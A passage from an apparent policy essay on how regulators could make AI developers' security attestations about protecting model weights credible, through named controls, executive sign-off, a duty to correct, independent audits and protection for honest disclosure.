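Asking for facts also helps with enforcement. An agency could ask about named controls, such as hardware keys, two-person approval and limits on copying, and make the developer list the systems each answer covers. It should also allow the answer "no", as New York's rule for finance firms does, so that the invented CISO could report the backup service. But a fixed list may lead developers to spend money on the listed controls when a different defence would stop more attackers. The agency would therefore have to revise the list often and ask separately for the results of attempted thefts.

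A senior signatory would help only if that person knew whether the attestation was true. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 makes chief executives certify their companies' financial reports, with up to 20 years in prison for wilful lies. Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth was the first chief executive to stand trial under that provision. Several of his finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud, but Scrushy denied knowing about it, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. For a security attestation, the CISO could sign for the controls, and the chief executive could sign to confirm having read the CISO's list of unrepaired flaws. The chief executive, who controls the budget, would then share the risk and find it harder to claim ignorance.

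Training can last for months, so the developer should also have a duty to correct the attestation if a control fails or turns out never to have worked. In *United States v. Sullivan* (2025), the Ninth Circuit noted that Sullivan left Uber's old statements to the FTC uncorrected. The court left open a question about executives who have no personal duty to disclose, and an express duty on the signers would settle it for attestations. The duty would need a threshold, such as any way to read the weights without a hardware key, so that reports of trivial faults did not distract from important ones.

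An independent audit is probably the most valuable addition. It made the largest difference in the deterrence calculation, and it is the only one of these measures that could reveal the open backup service before training began. But auditors can miss what a company hides from them, as prosecutors allege happened with Danielle Hillmer's cloud platform, and a firm the developer chooses and pays may be reluctant to find faults. The agency could choose the auditor, charge the developer for the work, and require the auditor to try to steal the weights as well as review documents. It would also have to vet the auditors closely, because anyone who learns how to steal the weights becomes a security risk.

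None of this will work well if answering honestly puts developers at risk. A law could keep disclosed flaws out of public records and bar the government from using a prompt, complete disclosure as the sole basis for a penalty. That protection should not cover lies, omitted flaws, or concealed thefts, and it should not oblige the agency to approve the training run. If the hypothetical CISO reports the backup service, the developer should not be fined for reporting it, but it should still have to close the service before training starts.
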